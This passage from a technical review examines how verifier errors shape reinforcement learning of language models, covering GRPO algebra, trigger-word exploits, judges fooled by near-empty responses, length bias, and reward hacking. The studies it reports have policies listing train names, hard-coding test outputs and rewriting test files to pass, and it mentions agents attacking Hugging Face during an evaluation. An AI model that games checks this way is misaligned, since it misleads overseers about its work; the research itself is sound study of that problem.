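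Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based verifier had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its J is 0.896. A language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J is about 0.50. Before the next step of the calculation, the rule keeps about 90% of the signal and the language model about half.

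The next step is the division by the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1 it equals √(m(1 − m)), so in a large group the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is J / √(m(1 − m)). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this expression. For the two MATH-500 verifiers it gives:

| Responses that are correct | Perfect verifier | Rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
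| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |

On the harder prompt, the rule still provides 94% of the perfect signal, while the model provides 31%. False positives do more damage there because most responses are wrong, and rewarding some of them raises the standard deviation of the rewards. J alone does not show this. Of two verifiers with a J of 0.5, one that accepts half of all wrong responses leaves a gap of 1.01 on the 10% prompt, while one that rejects half of all right responses leaves a gap of 2.29.

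Rad and colleagues go on to model a whole training run. If w is the probability of a wrong response, they find that it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · J/σ · w²(1 − w)²

with η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong responses die out or take over. As long as J is positive, they argue, errors change how long training takes and leave the end point alone. A J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps.

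Gupta and Joshi trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to write Python with randomly flipped rewards, and it improved or got worse depending on the sign of J. The type of error also mattered. With J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

J also gives a quick test for a hybrid in which a model checks the responses that a rule rejects. With the MATH-500 rule and model, the rule rejects every wrong response, so all of them reach the model, which accepts 33.6%. Even if the model accepted every correct response that the rule had rejected, J would be 1 − 0.336 = 0.664, well below the rule's 0.896. A second stage improves J only if it raises the false positive rate by less than it lowers the false negative rate.

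The untuned model that Huang and colleagues used was much more selective on DeepscaleR. Judging by the score they report for random guessing, only about 7 in 100 of the answers the rule rejected were actually correct. The model had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50 on these rejected answers, so out of 100 it would accept about 5, of which 3.5 would be correct and 1.5 wrong, a false positive rate of roughly 1.6%.

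A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* proposes rescaling the policy's updates, and one version needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rule's rejections. They also report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Nobody seems to have tested the corrections against a flaw that the policy was exploiting.

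### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

This algebra treats all wrong responses as interchangeable. If a verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response and never another, the average acceptance rate over both is a poor predictor of what the policy will learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how much difference this makes. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, a task on which a program can check every answer exactly. They then planted errors in the checker, among them the "python" trigger mentioned earlier, and recorded both the reward and the true accuracy. Some of the results, as the share of problems solved at the first attempt after training:

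| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts, although OLMo had not caught up by the end of its 500 steps. The two trigger words did far more harm. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and when they used a 32-billion-parameter policy.

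Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" led to different outcomes because each word tends to come with a different kind of response. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once every response contained the word, all the rewards were equal and learning stopped. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. It gave about −33.05 when asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637.

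J does not predict the collapse. If a checker wrongly accepts responses containing a certain word but never rejects a correct answer, J is 1 minus the false positive rate and cannot fall below zero. Early in the "python" run, few responses contained the word, so J was close to 1. According to the theory for random errors, the policy should have learned quickly. Instead, it found a type of response that was rewarded every time, while doing the arithmetic was rewarded only when the answer was correct. J then fell towards zero because of what the policy had learned.

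Egashira and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one run for each. Four examples:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
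|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases are correlated with slightly worse answers, to about the same degree. The more common one took over, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, while the rarer one disappeared before it could spread. The last two phrases are correlated with good answers, so they spread along with them until every output earned a reward and progress stopped.

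A false positive in the verifier does not affect a policy that never produces the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the trigger, "python", during the run and learned as if the verifier had no flaw. Testing the verifier alone therefore cannot show whether a policy can exploit a false positive.

Neither policy exploited "python" in the milder case mentioned earlier, where it was rewarded only half the time. The reason is not obvious, since the policies initially solved only about 20% of the problems and would have earned more reward by using the exploit. One possible explanation is that they learned to solve more than 50% of the problems before the exploit had spread, so it no longer offered an advantage. A run in which "python" was rewarded 80% of the time is consistent with this explanation. Qwen started to collapse, began to recover after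 about 100 steps, and ended below its normal level.

Lowering a checker's error rate does not always help. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but both policies did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

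Moya and colleagues work out when accepted errors grow, for a fixed verifier with no false negatives. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the policy's weights would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more probable. During training on the verifier's reward, q grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

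The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task counteracts the errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so the more the errors have spread, the more easily they spread further. The result assumes plain gradient ascent, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi regard the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as the largest gap in the field.

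### Where a false positive counts most

With GRPO, the same mistake by the verifier can have a large effect or a small one, depending on the rest of the group. If k responses out of G earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, each rewarded response has the advantage

A = √((G − k) / k)

If a group of eight responses contains one false positive and the other seven fail, k is 1 and the false positive gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65. If six of the others are rewarded, k is 7 and the advantage is √(1/7), or about +0.38, one seventh as large.

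When the policy cannot solve a prompt at all, it can learn from that prompt only through false positives. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 7.7% of groups of eight wrong responses contain at least one false positive. In the other groups, all eight rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. Prompts that the policy cannot solve can make up most of a hard dataset, as they did in the experiments by Agrawal, Liu and Huang described earlier.

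False negatives, by contrast, have their largest effect on easy prompts, where the policy has plenty of other correct responses to learn from. A correct response rejected while seven others pass gets an advantage of −2.65. On a hard prompt, rejecting the only correct response leaves all eight rewards at zero and produces no update, so the policy misses a chance to learn but learns nothing false.

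A model may learn odd habits to avoid having its responses rejected. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic after a delay. OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

### Collapse onto text with no content

Even when nobody plants trigger words, language models used as verifiers have similar flaws. Gupta and Joshi summarize *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao and colleagues, in which language models judged responses by comparing them with reference answers. Some responses contained only a symbol or a stock phrase that typically opens a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, 6.0%. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. These judges are no longer current,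 and the averages are not ordinary error rates because the texts were chosen to fool the judges.

The flaw is serious because a policy can easily exploit it. An empty or near-empty response is short, takes no ability to produce, and works on every prompt. On a hard prompt, the first such response to be accepted gets the largest advantage available. In a training run that Zhao and colleagues describe, 94.26% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted of the same two-word opener.

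*AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu, describes ten policies trained against a judge that answered yes or no on the MATH problems, with only the random seed changed. Gupta and Joshi report that five collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and settled there within about 170 steps. Chance presumably decided which policies produced an accepted empty response early enough for it to spread, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

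Li, Wu and Liu then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it on texts it had wrongly accepted. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training dropped from 655 to 42. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found other texts that the hardened judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so hardening protected against the texts from the first search but only some of the others. Zhao and colleagues reduced the false positive rate on their own set of texts to 0.1% by training a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong. They tested it only on fixed responses, not on outputs from a policy being trained against it.

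### How much error training tolerates

A policy can still learn well from a verifier that makes many errors. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving wrong answers a 1 and right answers a 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. If the reversals are treated as random errors, a 40% error rate in both directions gives a J of 0.2, so the theory also predicts slow learning. When 50% of the rewards were reversed, which makes J zero, the policy learned nothing.

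Naturally occurring flaws in a verifier can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on programming problems whose unit tests let some wrong programs through. The share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow in any of the three families tested, and it shrank in one. Gupta and Joshi report that the training reward was 8.37 points too high, while accuracy on new problems differed by 0.20. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, so the reward curve was misleading even though the policy was sound.

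The tolerance for wrong rewards depends on the policy. With 30% of the rewards reversed, J is 0.4, which in theory should only delay learning, yet Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. The Qwen result also needs some caution, because random rewards alone raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This may be partly because the problems were in its training data. The failure at 50% suggests that the reward still mattered in Lv and colleagues' experiment, but a gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence of a good reward.

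Tolerance also depends on how the errors are distributed. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors that would otherwise only slow learning can cause a permanent loss in performance if training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the point where the policy settles depends on J, so further training may not close the gap.

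Researchers who study noisy rewards disagree about what to optimize. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye recommend prioritizing precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend the highest J. For a long run with a capable policy, precision looks like the better guide, because false positives matter most on hard prompts and are the errors a policy can learn to produce. In mathematics with short answers, that favours a rule with a well-configured parser. Where the rule misses half of the correct answers, as in general science, a second stage is probably worth its risk, with a more trusted check on samples from the policy as it trains. The second stage would preferably be a discriminative model that has been tested on empty and meaningless responses.

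## How programs that check answers get gamed

Comparing a short answer with an answer key leaves the policy little to exploit, because the right answer is nearly all the designer wants. Longer responses, such as a logical rule, a program or a proof, have many properties that matter, and a checker usually tests only some of them. The checker can therefore apply its test correctly and still reward responses that defeat the purpose of the task.

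### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the response to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether every train gets the correct label. It does not compare the response with a reference, because differently worded rules can be equivalent.

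A response that only lists the eastbound trains by name ("train0 goes east" and so on) passes this test, but it contains no rule and is useless for a new train. To detect such responses, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same response again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches any train. The researchers call a response a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

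They gave 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty to a range of finished models. GPT-5 nano, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, or about 74%, and found a real rule on 3%. The original checker would have scored it at about 77% on these puzzles, well above the full GPT-5, which found a real rule on 50% and used a shortcut once.

Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles. Helff and colleagues counted 40 across all models in the easier half of the levels and 458 in the harder half, though GPT-5 nano accounted for about three quarters of the total. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at the highest. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution. Here too, most models cheated more often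 as the games got harder, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. On a hard task, a cheat may be the only passing response a model can find.

Helff and colleagues regard shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never used one. This comparison is weak because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models, which were trained with verifiable rewards, used no shortcuts either. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor and used 13 shortcuts.

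Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and the other with the renaming check. In the first run, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the original checker kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. The policy seems to have stopped getting better at finding rules while it got better at passing the original check. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

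There was only one run of each kind, and the altered checker catches only answers that rely on the trains' names. A response that lists all the attributes of each eastbound train is no more general than a list of names, but it would pass both the original check and the one with renamed trains, so comparing the two results would not reveal it. Testing the rule on trains not shown in the prompt would come closer to what the designer wants.

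### Tests that let wrong programs through

Unit tests have the same limitation, because they run a program on only a few of the inputs it should handle. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only visible tests or accepts printed output as evidence of correctness can reward code that does not implement the intended function.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is the most careful test of what such gaps do in training, and it found inflated rewards but no clear damage. Its main hypotheses and thresholds were preregistered (fixed before the data existed). Policies with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset. The reward in one arm came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and in the other from MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps.

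With the original tests, 8.37 points of extra training reward came with a loss of only 0.20 points on new exercises, marked with the larger test suites. The upper confidence bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the preregistered limit of 1.5. However, the policies in both arms gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new exercises, so a loss of 0.75 would still be roughly a third of the average gain.

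An audit that took little compute predicted before training where false positives would occur. It sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained policy and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On exercises the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

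Some of the additional tests were faulty and failed correct programs, so a second audit covered all 2,821 rewarded false positives. The first set of rules for separating wrong programs from correct ones classed 68.84% as wrong. After further review of individual exercises, the figure fell to 47.57%, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Replacing a weak test suite with a stronger one is therefore likely to introduce some false negatives.

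The untrained models already made these mistakes. On 9 of 11 exercises with persistent false positives, the typical wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs before training as after it. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training reinforced only wrong programs. The share of such groups did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other model families, though a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of them.

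On new exercises of the kind that the audit flags, the policies trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind. In a second model family they ended 1.39 points ahead, so the apparent harm may well be noise.

### Rewriting the test

When a policy can only submit a program, it can game the tests only if they miss a bug. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the policy can also change the test. The policy must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It works with two files, one with the problem and a place for the expression, the other with the test. The training reward depends on whether the test file reports success. A policy can get this reward by solving the problem, by making the test always report success, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The true reward, whether the expression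 solves the original problem, is easy to compute exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models on this task with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though cheating would have received the same reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a common kind of preparation for reinforcement learning. o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find a solution. After fine-tuning, the six models still almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation,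 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most probable token. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

This weakens the case for tolerating a few errors in a filter, because a small share of bad examples may do little harm during fine-tuning but still give later reinforcement learning something to amplify. DeepSeek also filtered fine-tuning data with an imperfect judge before a second round of reinforcement learning. The risk was probably smaller there because the later rewards for reasoning came from rules, whereas in Countdown-Code the filter and the reward had the same flaw.

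Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were examples of cheating. Cheating started sooner when that share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time with the 5% share, and roughly half the time with the 10% and 20% shares.

The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of Python problems where the policies could not edit the tests. Instead, they wrote programs that hard-coded the expected outputs of the visible tests. Among programs that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model labelled the programs, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones. Khalifa and colleagues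 also recount Anthropic's finding that Claude models that had learned to hack their rewards during training in production environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings.

Agents can also target a scorer outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. A report by the outside evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces the attack mainly to an effort to understand how a scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Because the agents were not being trained, the attack does not show a reward reinforcing the behaviour.

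The best remedy in Countdown-Code was to remove the cheating examples before fine-tuning. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Instructions not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but the stricter version drove the true reward to zero. A third remedy compared the files before and after each response and gave a reward of 1 − p instead of 1 if the response had tampered with them. This let the true reward recover, and larger values of p worked better.

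The size of p probably matters because GRPO compares each reward with the average for its group. With p = 0.5 a cheat earns 0.5, so training discourages it only in groups whose average reward is above 0.5. With p = 0.25 the average has to exceed 0.75. If a group of eight contains one cheat and seven failures, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, and the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real solution would. The penalty therefore works only if the policy can solve many of the problems honestly. Keeping the test file out of the policy's reach avoids this dependence.

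### Errors that spread between prompts

Leaky tests and an editable test file both reward wrong responses, but only the editable file led to a collapse. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends on the number of prompts for which the same wrong response is accepted.

They start from a known result about training with a KL penalty of coefficient β. If the optimization is perfect, the final policy is

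π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

If two responses to a prompt have the same reward r, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a wrongly accepted answer 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. As β approaches zero, the trained policy approaches 80% correct and 20% wrong. The wrong answer becomes twice as common, but it still makes up one in five accepted answers. In this ideal case, the policy's hacking comes from the reference model.

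Actual training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts. When the checker rewards a response to one prompt, the update can make the same response more likely on other prompts. Updates from prompts where the checker rejects that response have the opposite effect, so they may eliminate a wrong answer that is accepted on only one prompt. No updates counteract a wrong answer that the checker accepts on every prompt.

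Li and colleagues tested this with 64 multiplication problems and a model of only 101,706 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The number of accepted errors was always the same, but Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer:

| Condition | Wrong share of accepted answers | True accuracy |
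|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Same wrong answer accepted on all problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The suppression in the second row is clear, but the increase in the last row is within the margin of error and comes largely from one of ten runs. At three times the learning rate, the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs. With GRPO in its usual form, the wrong share fell by about 10 points when each error was confined to one problem and rose by 66 when all problems shared it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered, which supports their explanation.

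They also derive a rough threshold under simplifying assumptions. The influence of other prompts favours a wrong answer over the correct one when the share of prompts that accept the wrong answer is greater than the share of responses that currently pass the checker. For an error accepted on 30% of prompts, this influence would favour the error while 20% of responses pass and the correct answer once 50% pass. More precisely, each prompt is weighted by how likely the policy is to give the wrong answer there and how strongly updates carry over between prompts. Other influences on the policy are about as large, so the threshold indicates a direction but does not predict the final result.

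In a further experiment, the checker accepted both a shared error and scattered ones, and Li and colleagues repaired it to reject one kind or the other. Each repair eliminated the same number of wrongly accepted answers, but the policy's accuracy was 98.7% when the checker rejected the shared error and 90.9% when it rejected the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair was better.

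A KL penalty hurt accuracy here because it keeps the policy near the reference model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, and so prevents training from suppressing isolated errors. When the checker accepted a wrong answer on only one problem, raising the penalty's coefficient β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest this could reconcile the studies of code. The wrong programs in the leaky-test experiment differ from exercise to exercise, while editing the test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues have not measured u in either setting, and their model produces two-digit answers, so it is unknown whether the mechanism is as strong in a language model that writes programs.

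### Proofs of the wrong statement

DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data, but formal languages such as Lean make it possible to check them. A proof in Lean is code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows. But most problems are first written in ordinary language, and the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

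A small error in translating a problem into Lean can change what gets proved. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and −2 for integers, so if the translator declared a and b as natural numbers when the problem was about integers, a policy could prove that a − b is never negative. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit in which Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found systematic discrepancies between the informal problems and their formal statements in the Lean version of miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for testing provers.

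A policy could also game problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. If a problem asks for all the numbers that satisfy an equation, the policy could answer "the set of all numbers that satisfy the equation" and immediately prove that this is right. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) warns that Lean checks the proof but not whether the answer was derived, so it can accept an answer that solves nothing. The same paper uses Lean to find some bad translations. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the formal statement is wrong.

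The risk in training depends on who translates each problem into a formal statement. If people write the statements in advance, a mistranslation gives undeserved reward on one problem, much like a unit test that accepts wrong code. If the policy writes them and is rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts, it can write trivially provable statements for every problem.

Developers therefore add a check that the formal version keeps the meaning of the original. *Mathesis* (2025) uses GRPO to train a translator, with feedback on both the syntax and the meaning of its statements. *AIProver* (2026) uses Lean to check type-correctness and a judge to check whether the formal proof follows the original argument. *CriticLean* (2025) trains a language model to judge whether a formal statement matches its problem. Lean cannot check meaning, so these judges bring a learned model back into the process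 for that one step.

### What separates harmless from harmful errors

A high rate of false positives is not enough to cause a collapse. The leaky-test study included exercises on which every accepted program had been a false positive before training. In groups for these exercises that contained both accepted and rejected programs, 94.6% of the accepted programs were false positives, and only 14.9% of these groups included a correct program. Even so, accuracy on new exercises hardly changed. A bug that gets past the tests for one exercise usually doesn't help on the next, and on the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Listing train names or replacing a test, however, works on every prompt, so what the policy learns from one success helps it with the next problem.

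Even when an exploit works on every problem, the policy must produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code did not learn to edit the files, although this would have worked every time. Two of those six learned it after seeing a few examples. Being able to solve the task gives some protection, since honest solutions then earn the same reward, but some of Khalifa and colleagues' models gave up correct solutions in favour of cheating.

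A checker that is harmless for one policy may be harmful for another. The three original tests for an MBPP exercise would also accept a program that just returns the three expected outputs, and a policy that knew or could guess the tests could use this trick on every exercise. A search found no sign of such tricks among the rewarded false positives, but the policies that produced those programs had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The larger policies trained on Countdown-Code used this same trick on HumanEval.

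## Why responses grow longer even when the answer is checked exactly

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, although its reward had no term for length. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and average length and accuracy both jumped.

DeepSeek caused the jump in response length by raising the length limit. A response that reached the old limit before giving its answer left the checker nothing to compare, so it presumably earned no reward for accuracy. The old limit had therefore worked as a penalty on the longest responses. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growth as the policy learning to think for longer, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which doesn't fit a jump caused by a changed setting.

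Accuracy jumped at the same time, which suggests that some of the extra length was useful, but not that all of it was. DeepSeek reports that the finished R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, but still reasons for longer than it needs to on some simple questions. A reward for correct answers can produce both results. Suppose that 3,000 more tokens raise the chance of a right answer from 20% to 40% on a hard question, and from 95% to 96% on an easy one. The expected reward rises in both cases and there is no penalty for length, so training favours the longer response even on the easy question, where it hardly improves accuracy.

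The loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the policy's weights, can also make responses longer by treating long and short ones differently, whether or not length helps the policy reach right answers.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the loss still has to set how much each token counts. The original version averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. With G responses in the group, each token of response i has the weight

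A_i / (G × |o_i|)

where A_i is the advantage and |o_i| the number of tokens. A variant called DAPO takes a single average over all the tokens in the group, so that each token has the weight A_i divided by the total number of tokens. Here are the weights, in ten-thousandths, for a group with two right and two wrong responses:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Original GRPO | Average over all tokens |
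|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,500 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Right | 2,500 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −1 | −0.625 | −1.0 |

Under the original loss, each token in a wrong 4,000-token response gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token response. For correct responses, the same division by length favors short ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

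*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies GRPO's division by response length as a bias and argues that it may account for part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Its correction, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and also the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives questions different weights depending on their difficulty. The paper also found the length division in open-source code for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, although PPO's objective does not include it.

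It is unclear whether DeepSeek's run had this bias. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* averages over responses without dividing by length. GRPO comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) both cite that paper for the algorithm, but their formulas for it include the division. If DeepSeek's code followed the formula in the R1 paper, the division cannot explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. The name GRPO now covers several losses that treat length differently, so a developer has to check the code to know which one a run used.

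The evidence that the division lengthens responses in practice is fairly limited. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. The weak penalty on long wrong answers could explain this difference, but leaving out the wrong responses also changes much else about training.

Removing the division does not seem to reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with both versions of the loss. With the original loss, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had average scores of 35.9, 42.8 and 51.8 across eight benchmarks. With the loss averaged over all tokens, they scored 36.5, 42.6 and 51.9. These runs lasted only 160 steps and capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so we can't tell from them what happens when responses grow as long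 as R1-Zero's.

### An opposing derivation

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives that GRPO lengthens responses only if right responses are longer than wrong ones.

Their argument starts from how a response ends, which is when the policy picks a special end token. Reinforcing any other token makes the policy a little more likely to continue, while reinforcing the end token makes it more likely to stop. A response of L tokens has L − 1 ordinary tokens and one end token, all with the same advantage A, so its net push towards length is (L − 1)A − A. Summing over the N responses in a group, and using the fact that the advantages add up to zero, gives

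Φ = N σ (L_right − L_wrong)

where L_right and L_wrong are the average lengths of right and wrong responses and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of a group of eight are right, σ is 0.5. With averages of 3,000 tokens for right responses and 2,500 for wrong ones, Φ is +2,000 and the policy lengthens. If the averages were the other way round, it would shorten by the same measure. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever link between length and correctness already exists in the policy's responses, and that a policy cannot raise its reward by lengthening alone.

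Han and colleagues' analysis differs from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* mainly in its loss, which averages over all tokens, so their result does not cover the loss that the other paper criticizes. They also assume that every response ends with an end token, which is false for responses cut off at the length limit, and they count every ordinary token as an equal push to continue, although stopping is a realistic option at only a few points in a response. The sign of Φ is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

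Repeating their calculation with the length division put back gives a push proportional to

σ × (average of 1/L over wrong responses − average of 1/L over right responses)

In the group from the table, right and wrong responses both average 2,500 tokens, so the loss without division by length does not push the policy toward longer or shorter responses. The original loss, which divides by length, pushes it toward longer ones because 1/L averages 0.000625 for the wrong responses and 0.0004 for the right ones. If the long wrong response had 6,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the wrong responses would be longer on average than the right ones. The loss without the division would then shorten responses, while the original loss would still lengthen them.

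Very short responses dominate an average of 1/L, so dividing each response's loss by its length L makes responses longer when some of the wrong ones are very short, as abandoned attempts might be. If right and wrong responses have the same distribution of lengths, the preference for short right answers cancels the preference for long wrong ones, and the division has no net effect. Both papers can therefore be right about the loss they analyse, and the bias in the original loss depends on the policy's responses as well as on the formula.

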